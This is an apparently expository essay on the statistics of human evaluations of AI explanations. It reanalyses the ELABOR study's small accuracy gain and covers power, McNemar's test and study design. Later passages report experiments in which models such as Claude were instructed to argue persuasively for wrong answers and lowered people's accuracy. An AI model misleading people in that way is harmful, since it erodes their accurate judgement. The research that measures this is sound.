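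Choosing the best of several explanations raises the same issue. ELABOR can pick the elaboration that makes its answer predictor most confident for any new question, so the selection is part of the system. The model answered 54.2% of QASC questions correctly with this method, compared with 52.2% when using the elaboration most similar to the question. But the method may favour texts that name one of the options, because these probably make the predictor more confident. If people pick the best text instead, the result applies to the system with their help.

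Researchers could also choose explanations by testing them on people, but they would then need new participants to measure the benefit, because a useless explanation can appear to help by chance. Suppose they show each of ten useless explanations of a question to a different group of ten people, each of whom has a 78% chance of answering correctly anyway. There is a 58% chance that everyone in at least one group will answer correctly.

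To choose a model to write their arguments, Palta and colleagues had four people compare texts by four models on 40 question-and-answer pairs. They picked GPT-4o's texts most often. The main study used different pairs, which kept selection and measurement separate. Palta and colleagues wanted to find out whether any model could sway people's judgements, so it made sense to use the most convincing one, because if a weaker model had failed, a stronger one might still have succeeded. This choice also means their results can't show how persuasive an average model would be.

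## What 78 against 81 correct answers can show

Even if an explanation has no effect, two groups will rarely get the same number of questions right, because some annotators make lucky guesses and others click on the wrong option. Before crediting the ELABOR elaborations with the three extra correct answers, we need to know how large a gap chance alone tends to produce.

### Treating the rounds as two separate samples

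The simplest analysis treats the two rounds as unrelated sets of 100 answers, each of them right or wrong. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two scores would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment many times. With *p₀* and *p₁* for the two scores and *n* for the number of questions in each round, it is

SE = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n) = √(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.81 × 0.19/100) = 0.057

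The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of 5.7 points, so chance alone would typically produce a larger gap than the one Wang and colleagues found.

A confidence interval gives a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, which here means from about −8 to +14 points. If researchers calculated such intervals in many studies, and all their assumptions were correct, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this doesn't mean any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

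A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero and every other assumption in the calculation were correct. Here it is about 0.60, so if the elaborations had no effect, a gap of three or more questions in either direction would occur about 60% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

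The calculation assumes that the elaborations are useless, so the 60% is not the probability that they are. Experts make this kind of mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and other professionals interpret such results. In one of them, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or shows how probable it is.

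One of the "other assumptions" is that the two groups of workers were alike apart from the elaborations. If they weren't, even a very small p-value could have come from some other difference between the groups.

### Using the fact that the questions were the same

Both rounds used the same 100 questions, so their results are related. Some questions are easy for almost everyone and others are hard. Comparing the rounds question by question can remove much of that variation.

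Each question has one of four outcomes. Both groups got it right, both got it wrong, only the explanation group got it right (a gain), or only the question-only group did (a loss). If both groups got a question right, or both got it wrong, it doesn't favour either group. McNemar's test therefore uses only the gains and losses. If the elaborations made no difference, each changed question would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance that the tosses would come out at least as unevenly as the real gains and losses. For *m* changed questions, of which *k* went in the less common direction, the exact version is

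p = 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k)] / 2ᵐ

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *m*.

Wang and colleagues don't report the gains and losses, but gains must have outnumbered losses by three. In the most favourable case, the explanation group gained three questions and lost none. The probability that all three changes would be gains by chance is 1/8, and three losses would be just as uneven, so the p-value is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. In the least favourable case, the explanation group gained all 22 questions that the other group missed but lost 19 others, and the p-value is about 0.76.

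The exact test is strict enough to miss some real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how several versions of the test behave in 9,595 situations with no true difference. At the 5% level, where false alarms are allowed in up to 5% of cases, the exact version gave them in only 2% on average. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. They also accept the asymptotic version, which divides the difference between gains and losses by the square root of their sum and looks up the result on a normal curve. It finds slightly more real differences but sometimes slightly exceeds the 5% limit.

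| Gained | Lost | Exact p | Mid-p | Asymptotic p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 18 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 22 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third row is roughly what we would expect if a question's results in the two rounds were unrelated. Its asymptotic p-value is 0.60, the same as in the simple analysis. The real number of changed questions was probably smaller, since a question that is hard for one group tends to be hard for the other. But no split makes the result significant at the 5% level with either version of the test. To reach that level with the exact version, the explanation group would have had to gain at least six questions, even if it lost none.

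McNemar's test also treats the two groups of annotators as fixed. It assumes that the changed questions are independent, although one careless annotator who answered many questions could have caused several losses. A significant result would have been evidence that these two groups differed on questions of this kind, but a researcher would also have to account for variation between annotators to find out whether new groups would differ in the same way.

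### What majority voting does to the scores

The scores of 78 and 81 probably come from majority votes among three workers, so they describe groups rather than individuals. Suppose each worker independently has a chance *p* of being right. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance that the majority is right is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

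If all questions are equally hard, a majority score of 78% corresponds to an individual accuracy of about 69.7%, and 81% to 72.1%. The gain for a single reader would then be 2.4 points instead of three. This figure is more relevant because most people who read an explanation don't then vote on the answer with two others.

The vote can change the size of a gain much more than this on individual questions. In each row below, the explanation raises individual accuracy by ten points:

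| Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy | Gain in the majority score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% → 15% | 0.7% → 6.1% | 5.4 points |
| 30% → 40% | 21.6% → 35.2% | 13.6 points |
| 70% → 80% | 78.4% → 89.6% | 11.2 points |
| 85% → 95% | 93.9% → 99.3% | 5.4 points |

The vote overstates the benefit of explanations on questions of medium difficulty and understates it on very easy or very hard ones. Two studies could therefore report different gains from equally helpful explanations only because one used a vote and the other averaged individual answers.

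The conversion to 69.7% and 72.1% depends heavily on assuming that all the questions are equally difficult. If everyone knew the answer to 75 of the questions and each worker had only a 20% chance on each of the other 25, the majority would get about 78 right, as in the experiment, but the average worker would get 80. A researcher can avoid this guesswork by reporting the individual answers as well as the votes.

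The formula also counts every three-way tie as wrong. If individual accuracy is 69.7% and the wrong answers are spread evenly over the seven wrong options, about 16 questions in 100 will end in a three-way tie that includes the gold answer. Breaking these ties at random would make about five of them correct, which is more than the gap between the rounds. In practice, such ties would be less common because wrong answers usually cluster on one or two tempting options.

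### How a small study can mislead

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 16 points when the standard error is 5.7 points. The elaborations would have had to correct at least 16 of the 22 wrong answers for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting their effect.

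The ELABOR experiment was a normal size for the field. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 41 papers from a major 2019 conference on language technology in which people had rated the output of computer models. In 57% of the experiments, three people rated each item, and 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer. Card and colleagues simulated experiments with three raters and 100 items. Under the conditions typical of most of their data, these experiments were too likely to miss a real difference between two models if it was smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. That threshold doesn't apply to the ELABOR experiment, because ratings vary differently from right and wrong answers, but the ELABOR experiment also risked missing a real difference because it was small.

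A study with low power can miss a real effect, and Gelman and Carlin point out that its significant results are also often badly wrong. In an experiment like ELABOR's, a difference must be at least 11 points to be significant. If the true gain is three points, every significant difference will be more than three times too large, and some will be in the wrong direction.

Gelman and Carlin calculate three quantities for an assumed true effect: the power, the share of significant results with the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant results, ignoring their direction, divided by the true effect. With *D* for the true effect, *s* for the standard error and Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, the first two are

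power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

wrong-sign share = Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / power

With a standard error of 5.7 points, the results are:

| True gain | Power | Significant results in the wrong direction | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 31% | 13 |
| 3 points | 8% | 8% | 4.6 |
| 6 points | 18% | under 1% | 2.4 |
| 10 points | 42% | under 0.1% | 1.5 |

If the true gain is three points, statistically significant results would show an average gain of almost 14 points. Someone who read only about those results would think the elaborations help more than four times as much as they do.

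Comparing the rounds question by question wouldn't necessarily help much. Suppose the elaborations correct 3% of the answers and spoil none, and nothing else changes between the rounds. This is the easiest possible case for McNemar's test, yet the exact version would still give a significant result only about 8% of the time, and the asymptotic version about 35% of the time.

Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumed gain on outside evidence, and considering a range of effects if that evidence is weak. There is little such evidence on how much ELABOR's texts help people, so the table covers gains from one to ten points. The assumed gain shouldn't simply be the one the experiment found because, as Greenland and colleagues explain, power calculated from the observed result is only the p-value in another form and adds no information.

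Gelman and Carlin illustrate the problem with a study of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). But earlier research had found that such differences are usually around one percentage point or less, and Gelman and Carlin expected this one to be well below that. Even if the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

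Daniel Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) that, instead of these calculations, it is usually better to report the smallest difference that could have been significant, or an estimate corrected for the selection of significant results. In the ELABOR experiment, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points, and calculating it doesn't require guessing the true effect. This is an advantage because a sceptic can make almost any small study look hopeless by assuming a tiny true effect.

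Gelman's reply to an earlier version of this criticism appears in Lakens (2025), *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. He explains that the calculations are mainly meant for cases where people select results by their significance. He rarely does this himself, so he rarely needs the calculations in his own applied work, but he still recommends them to others. Both sides agree that significant results from small studies tend to overestimate effects.

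The three-point gap wasn't statistically significant, so selecting for significant results hasn't inflated it, but it is still a very noisy estimate. If the true gain were exactly three points, people would score lower with the elaborations than without them in more than a quarter of experiments of this size.

### Which effects fit the data

The experiment's best estimate is a gain of three points, but many other values fit the data almost as well. In the simple analysis, we can calculate a p-value for any assumed effect, not just for zero. A true gain of six points has the same p-value as no effect, 0.60, because both are three points away from the observed difference. The p-value is 0.22 for a gain of ten points and 0.16 for a loss of five. Only losses of more than about eight points and gains of more than about 14 have p-values below 0.05.

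The experiment therefore can't show whether the elaborations did nothing, misled people slightly, or helped them a good deal. A gain of ten points would be well worth having, because it would cut people's mistakes nearly in half. A loss of five points would be a good reason not to show people the elaborations.

Concluding from the p-value of 0.60 that the elaborations don't help would be just as wrong. With 8% power, a true gain of three points would fail to reach significance 92% of the time, so a non-significant result is very weak evidence against such a gain. Reporting the confidence interval makes this mistake less likely. Lytsy and colleagues describe research with Australian students in which 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

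From their two scores, Wang and colleagues could have concluded only that workers answered three more questions correctly with the elaborations. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from an eight-point loss to a 14-point gain.

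## How many people and questions a conclusive study needs

A study that could settle whether ELABOR's texts help people would have to be much larger than the original. The simplest way to work out its size is to treat every answer as independent, as if a different person answered each question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from *p₀* to *p₁*, each group then needs

N = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

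answers. The 7.85 is roughly the square of 2.8, the number of standard errors that 80% power requires. For 78% against 81%, the result is about 2,840 answers per group.

| True gain over 78% | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 26,500 |
| 3 points | 2,840 |
| 5 points | 980 |
| 10 points | 220 |
| 14 points | 100 |

With 100 answers per group, a study can reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more. A rougher estimate of 16 points is based on a constant standard error of 5.7 points, but the standard error shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

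### When answers share workers and questions

In practice, 2,840 answers rarely come from 2,840 people. Most annotators answer many questions, so one very able person can raise a group's score through many answers. Answers to the same question are also related, because everyone in the explanation group reads the same explanation, and a misleading one can mislead them all.

Suppose each group has *m* workers, and all of them answer the same *n* questions. The variance of the measured difference, which is the square of its standard error, is then

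variance = 2σ_w²/m + τ²/n + 2σ_e²/(mn)

- σ_w is the standard deviation of accuracy among workers, which measures how much their ability varies.
- τ is the standard deviation of the explanation's effect across questions.
- σ_e is the remaining noise in a single answer, for example from a lucky guess or a slip of the mouse.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) derives the general version of the formula for psychology experiments in which people respond to words, faces or other items. Question difficulty doesn't appear in the formula because both groups answer the same questions.

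Suppose σ_w is ten points, so that about two thirds of workers have an accuracy between 68% and 88%. With five workers per group, chance differences in ability between the groups alone give the difference in their accuracy a standard error of √(2 × 0.10²/5), or 6.3 points. Useless explanations could therefore easily appear to raise or lower accuracy by six points. Giving the same people more questions wouldn't reduce this error, because it would only measure their unequal abilities more precisely. With 50 workers per group, this standard error falls to 2 points.

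Too few questions cause a similar problem. Suppose the explanations add three points on average, but τ is 20 points, so some help a great deal and others do harm. With 100 questions, this variation alone gives a standard error of 0.20/√100, or 2 points. Hiring more workers can't reduce this error, because the 100 explanations may happen to be better or worse than usual. The power to detect the three-point gain is therefore only about 32% even with an unlimited number of workers. To reach 80%, the study would need at least 350 questions.

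The value of 20 points for τ is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If τ were 10 points, the highest possible power with 100 questions would be 85%.

Judd and colleagues find that many researchers expect a study to reach adequate power eventually if it adds enough participants. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. If a study has 300 participants and ten items, or the reverse, adding ten to the smaller number will usually increase power much more than adding ten to the larger.

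A researcher who only wants to know about these 100 questions can leave out τ²/n, and a large enough group of workers will give her a precise answer. But she can then claim only that these texts helped with these questions. Wang and colleagues sampled their 100 questions at random from a larger set and drew a conclusion about their generator in general, so the variation between questions matters for their purpose.

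Treating related answers as independent also causes false alarms. To calculate how many, we need a value for σ_e. At 78% accuracy, a right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.17. If worker ability accounts for 0.01 of this and question difficulty for 0.04, about 0.12 remains, so σ_e is about 35 percentage points.

Suppose five workers per group answer 100 questions each, and the explanations have no effect. A researcher who treats the 500 answers per group as independent will calculate a standard error of 2.6 points, although the true standard error is 6.7. She will find a significant difference about 44% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

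### More questions, with a few for each worker

Few people would answer 350 questions carefully, but each worker can answer a small share of them. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who can manage 15 responses each. If the researcher splits them into three groups of ten and gives each group its own 15 items, the study covers 45 items instead of the 15 it would cover if everyone responded to the same set, and nobody has to give more responses.

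When each worker answers *k* of the *n* questions, and every question gets as many answers with the explanation as without it, the noise term becomes 2σ_e²/(mk). The other two terms stay the same.

The best value of *k* depends on how much people differ from each other and how noisy their individual answers are. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) examined this trade-off in *Power Contours*, using several kinds of psychology and neuroscience experiment. In one dataset, 504 people repeatedly chose cards in a gambling task. Using 40 choices per person instead of five cut the number of people needed for the same power from 400 to 200. Going from 40 choices to 100 brought little further gain.

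With the values assumed here, ability and noise give one worker's score a variance of 0.01 + 0.1225/k, where k is the number of questions she answers. Raising k from 1 to 20 cuts this variance by 88%, but raising it from 20 to 100 cuts the remainder by only 30%. Workers may also be tired or bored by the hundredth question, so 20 seems a reasonable number.

A larger version of the ELABOR experiment could use all 926 of QASC's development questions. With 463 workers per group and 20 questions each, every question would get ten answers in each group. The variance of the difference would be

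2 × 0.10²/463 + 0.20²/926 + 2 × 0.35²/(463 × 20) = 0.000113

The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.1 points, and the power to detect a three-point gain is 81%. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the workers would cost about $2,300 at the $15 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, plus the marketplace's fees.

This design needs 9,260 answers per group, more than three times as many as the simple calculation gives. The researcher could instead collect the 2,840 answers from 142 workers per group, each answering 20 questions from a set of 100, but under the same assumptions the power would be 22% rather than 80%.

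### What counterbalancing saves

In a counterbalanced study, differences in ability between workers cancel out. With the same total of 2m workers, each answering all *n* questions once, the variance is

variance = ω²/(2m) + τ²/n + 2σ_e²/(mn)

The new symbol, ω, is the standard deviation of the explanation's effect across workers. It is usually smaller than the variation in ability, because people who differ greatly in how much they know may still benefit by similar amounts. The table shows the power to detect a three-point gain with 100 questions, assuming that ω is five points and the other values are unchanged.

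| Workers in total | Separate groups: standard error | Power | Counterbalanced: standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 points | 7% | 3.4 points | 14% |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 18% | 2.2 points | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 30% | 2.0 points | 32% |

Counterbalancing helps most when there are few workers, but it can't make up for too few questions. If a study used all 926 questions and gave each worker 20, it would need about 380 workers for 80% power with counterbalancing, compared with 926 workers with separate groups. Judd and colleagues also prefer having people take part in both conditions when power is the main concern, though they warn about carry-over and participants guessing the study's purpose.

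These figures are based on the normal curve, which slightly overstates the statistical power of studies with few workers. Judd and colleagues offer a free online calculator that corrects for this.

### Analysing the answers

The analysis also has to allow for differences between workers and between questions. Averaging each worker's answers and comparing the two groups with an ordinary test accounts for differences between workers, but not for the possibility that other questions might have given a different result. A mixed-effects logistic regression accounts for both. *HANSEL* (2026), which describes an interface for checking the work of AI agents on the web, uses this kind of model to analyse whether people's answers were correct.

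The model predicts the probability *P* that a particular worker answers a particular question correctly. For separate groups, it is

log[P/(1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁x + u_w + v_q + s_q x

The left side is the log-odds, a scale without upper or lower limits, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. The researcher sets *x* to ½ if the worker saw the explanation and to −½ if she didn't. β₀ sets the general level of accuracy, and β₁ is the explanation's average effect. The other terms describe departures from the average:

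- *u_w* is higher for a more able worker.
- *v_q* is higher for an easier question.
- *s_q* is higher for a question whose explanation helps more than most.

The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects (β₀ and β₁) with random effects, which treat the workers and questions as samples from larger populations. It mainly estimates how much people vary, rather than relying on separate estimates for hundreds of them. In a counterbalanced study, the researcher adds a term *t_w x* to account for workers who benefit more or less than average. She can't estimate this term with separate groups, because nobody answers in both conditions.

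Leaving out *s_q* means assuming that every explanation helps equally, which can make the result look far more certain than it is. The software sometimes fails to find a solution for a model with many random effects. When that happens, Judd and colleagues suggest dropping the more complicated terms that are likely to be close to zero. It is best to choose the order for dropping them before seeing the data.

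Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the researcher should convert the result to percentage points. A rise from 78% to 81% corresponds to a β₁ of about 0.18. The same β₁ adds 4.6 points for someone with a 50% chance of being right, but only 1.1 points for someone with a 93% chance. The researcher can use the model to predict accuracy for all workers and questions with and without the explanation, then report the difference between the two averages.

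### Simulating the study first

The variance formulas give a good first estimate, but they don't cover every complication, such as a ceiling effect or people who leave halfway. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the experiment many times and counting how often the planned analysis detects the effect.

1. Choose the design and the analysis, for example 463 workers per group with 20 questions each, followed by the mixed-effects model.
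2. Assume values for accuracy without help, the average gain, and the variation between workers and between questions. For the model above, the researcher has to convert them to log-odds.
3. Let the computer invent the workers and questions. It gives each worker an ability at random, and each question a difficulty and an effect of its explanation.
4. Calculate the probability of a correct answer for each worker and question, and let chance decide whether the answer is right.
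5. Analyse the invented answers exactly as planned, and note whether the result is significant and in the right direction.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 1,000 times. The share of successes is the estimated power.

If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 1,000 repetitions will typically be off by a little over one percentage point. The researcher can then change the numbers of workers and questions until the power is high enough. A simulation in which the explanation has no effect is also useful for checking the analysis. If much more than 5% of its repetitions give significant results, something is wrong with the analysis.

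The hardest step in a power calculation is choosing the assumptions. To simulate experiments in which people rate texts, Card and colleagues needed seven values, including how much raters differ and how much their preferences for one model over another vary. Published papers rarely report these values, so Card and colleagues estimated them from several large datasets with many ratings per text. A pilot study can help, but an estimate of variation from ten workers is very uncertain. They therefore advise calculating power for a range of plausible values.

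### What to decide before collecting answers

A large study can still mislead if the researcher chooses the outcome or the exclusions after seeing the answers. She can guard against this with preregistration, which means putting a dated plan in a public archive before the study begins. The plan should settle at least these points:

- **The primary outcome.** The share of individual answers that match the gold answer is a good choice. Majority votes, confidence and speed can be secondary outcomes. If a researcher tests five unrelated outcomes and the explanation affects none of them, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be significant.
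- **The smallest gain that matters.** This depends on what the explanation costs the reader. A gain of one point may not be worth an extra half-minute of reading per question, but it could be for a medical question.
- **Exclusions.** The plan should state which workers and answers to leave out, and what to do about a gold answer that turns out to be wrong.
- **The numbers of workers and questions, and when to stop.** A researcher who keeps adding workers until the result is significant will find effects that aren't there.
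- **The analysis**, including a simpler model in case the first one fails.

A disappointing result is more informative if the researcher decides in advance the smallest gain that would matter. Suppose she chooses three points, runs the 926-question study and finds a gain of half a point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 2.6 points. Since the whole interval is below three points, she can conclude that the explanations probably don't help enough to matter.

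Researchers can base the plan on a standard form for describing studies in which people evaluate language technology, which Shimorina and Belz (2021) introduced in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends the form for planning because researchers can answer most of its questions before a study starts. Belz and Thomson (2024) revised it in *HEDS 3.0*. The revised form has questions on how many items people evaluate and how the researchers selected them, and three on statistical power, covering the method, the result and where to find the details. Its instructions state that every evaluation experiment should include a power analysis.

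The form is mainly for studies in which people judge a system's output. A researcher who tests whether explanations help should therefore also describe how she assigned people to groups, what the comparison group saw, and how many people dropped out of each group.

### What researchers report in practice

Researchers in this field still almost never use power analysis. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts written by models. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence. About 15% didn't give the number of texts evaluated, and 23% didn't give the number of annotators. Among the papers that gave these numbers, the medians were 170 texts and three annotators.

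Mei and colleagues counted an item as reported if a paper gave any information about it, so reporting is probably worse than their figures indicate. Most of these studies collected judgements of quality rather than answers to questions, but variation between annotators affects both. In a study like ELABOR's, with three workers per group and a standard deviation of ten points in workers' ability, chance differences between workers alone would give the difference between the groups a standard error of 8.2 points.

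There is little sign of progress on power analysis since 2021. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) examined 48 papers from 2021 with human evaluations and found no power analyses either. Twelve included a significance test.

Other kinds of reporting have improved, though unevenly. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the number of items for 86% of the tasks, but gave information about training for only 18.7%. They described annotation less fully when it was used to evaluate a model than when it was used to build a dataset. Reporting improved until about 2022 and more slowly after that. In a check on 72 tasks, the language model matched the agreed human labels about as often as two people matched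 each other, so the overall pattern is probably reliable even if some individual entries are wrong.

Researchers may have trained their annotators or planned their sample sizes without mentioning it. Readers can check much more if the researchers publish the raw answers, one per row. Each row should contain an anonymous worker number, the question, the condition, the chosen option, whether it was correct, and the answer's place in the worker's sequence. Anyone could then recalculate the result without majority votes, or test whether a few workers or questions produced most of the gain. The next team could also estimate σ_w and τ from these data instead of guessing them. Of the 48 papers that Gehrmann and colleagues examined, one had released its human evaluation data.

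## What larger experiments found about right and wrong explanations

An average gain such as ELABOR's three points can hide two opposite effects. Explanations presumably help people when they support the gold answer and mislead them when they support a wrong option. Researchers can measure the two effects separately by recording which option each explanation supports.

Let *a* be the share of explanations that support the right answer. If these change accuracy by *g* points and the others change it by *w* points, which is usually a negative number, then

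average effect = a × g + (1 − a) × w

With one of its answer predictors, ELABOR answered 64% of QASC's development questions correctly. If 64% of its elaborations also supported the gold answer, the three-point gain could mean that all the elaborations helped a little. It could also mean that the supporting ones added 10 points and the others subtracted 9.4, because 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 9.4 is about three. In the second case, a system that was right more often would help people far more. Wang and colleagues don't split their results this way, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

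If wrong explanations do harm, explanations raise accuracy overall only when enough of them are right. Setting the average effect to zero and solving for *a* gives the break-even share:

break-even share = −w / (g − w)

This is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 9.4, it is 48%.

### Adding an explanation to an answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both effects on questions that few people can answer from memory. They wrote 32 two-option questions using two children's books of surprising facts, tested them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (the answer is no).

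The main experiment had 308 participants, all US adults from Prolific. Kim and colleagues preregistered it and chose the sample size with a power analysis. Each participant answered eight questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI system whose explanations came from ChatGPT. The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, which means that Theta's responses varied in three ways:

- The answer was right or wrong.
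- The response did or didn't include an explanation.
- It did or didn't include three links to sources.

Each participant saw one response of each of the eight kinds, on randomly assigned questions. To get explanations for both right and wrong answers, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to explain. They let participants open the links but asked them not to search the web. They didn't tell participants whether their answers were right.

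| Theta's response | Accuracy with the answer only | Accuracy with the answer and an explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no links | 67.2% | 78.2% | +11.0 |
| Wrong, no links | 21.8% | 17.2% | −4.6 |
| Right, with links | 73.4% | 79.9% | +6.5 |
| Wrong, with links | 31.8% | 23.1% | −8.7 |

People agreed with Theta more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a model's wrong answer or explanation. Participants apparently had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. When there were no links, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

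From these figures, the break-even share is 4.6/15.6, or 29%, without links and 8.7/15.2, or 57%, with them. Theta was right half the time, but the formula also gives the average effect for other shares, if the gains and losses stay the same:

| Share of right answers | Effect of explanations without links | Effect of explanations with links |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.1 points | −4.1 points |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | +3.2 points | −1.1 points |
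| 75% | +7.1 points | +2.7 points |
| 95% | +10.2 points | +5.7 points |

The difference between the two columns may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that links changed how the effect of explanations depended on whether Theta was right. Averaging the results with and without links gives a gain of 8.8 points when Theta is right, a loss of 6.7 when it is wrong, and a break-even share of about 43%. Even this share is a rough estimate. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for the 4.6-point loss runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of two. The statistical model also left out differences between questions in how much an explanation helps, which matters with only 12 questions.

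The comparison group in this experiment also saw Theta's answer, so the changes measure only what the explanation added. The answer alone already had a large effect, since people were right 67.2% of the time when it was right and 21.8% when it was wrong. The questions were also easy to get wrong. People accepted Theta's answer alone more often when it was wrong than when it was right, presumably because the true facts were surprising. Because a wrong answer alone had already brought accuracy down to 21.8%, adding an explanation could not lower it much further, though it could on easier questions.

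Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which gave readers a way to catch the error. The one for the Brazil question said yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People who read a self-contradictory explanation answered correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the other wrong explanations. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

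The links helped too, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' accuracy was 31.8% with links and 21.8% without.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also compared answers with explanations to answers alone. Their 320 participants, 40 in each of eight groups, read short profiles. Four groups predicted whether a student would pass a class, and four predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. For each task, one group saw only the predictions, and the other three also saw explanations, which were neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

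Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

The formula shows why the average changed so little. If an explanation makes people *r* points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong, then on a two-option question *g* is r and *w* is −r. The average effect is

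a × r − (1 − a) × r = (2a − 1) × r

When an AI is right 70% of the time, a five-point rise in acceptance of its answers raises accuracy by only two points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

### Comparing explanations with no help

A company needs a comparison like Kim and colleagues' to decide whether to show explanations next to its model's answers, but deciding whether to consult the model at all requires knowing how well people do without it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz of ten two-option questions that included trivia and forecasts.

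The researchers randomly assigned 180 people to take the quiz alone and 354 to take it while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, Claude was randomly assigned to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that their partner's advice might not be helpful.

People answered 70.2% of the questions correctly on their own. Claude's arguments for the right answer raised accuracy to 82.4%, a gain of 12.2 points (standard error 2.0), and its arguments for the wrong answer lowered accuracy to 55.1%, a loss of 15.1 points (standard error 2.6). Another 354 people chatted with human persuaders, who raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up experiment with a different mix of questions, DeepSeek v3's arguments raised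 accuracy by 8.3 points when they supported the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 points when they supported the wrong one.

The model in these conversations had instructions to mislead people half the time. When an ordinary model explains a wrong answer, it has usually made a mistake, and its explanation may be more or less convincing than a deliberately misleading one.

People also became warier during the quiz. Their acceptance of Claude's wrong suggestions fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their acceptance of its right suggestions did not fall significantly. So *g* and *w* can depend on *a*. People have little reason to suspect a model that is right 95% of the time, so each of its rare wrong explanations might do more harm than the experiment suggests.

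Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, show how much of an apparent benefit can come from the AI's answer alone. They gave 100 science and engineering students ten visual puzzles each, which involved choosing the missing panel from eight options. The 20 students who worked alone got 24.6% right. The other 80, in four equal groups, saw answers from AI systems that were right on 60% of the puzzles. One group saw only the answers, and the other three also saw either a written explanation, a map of the important parts of the image, or the probability of each option.

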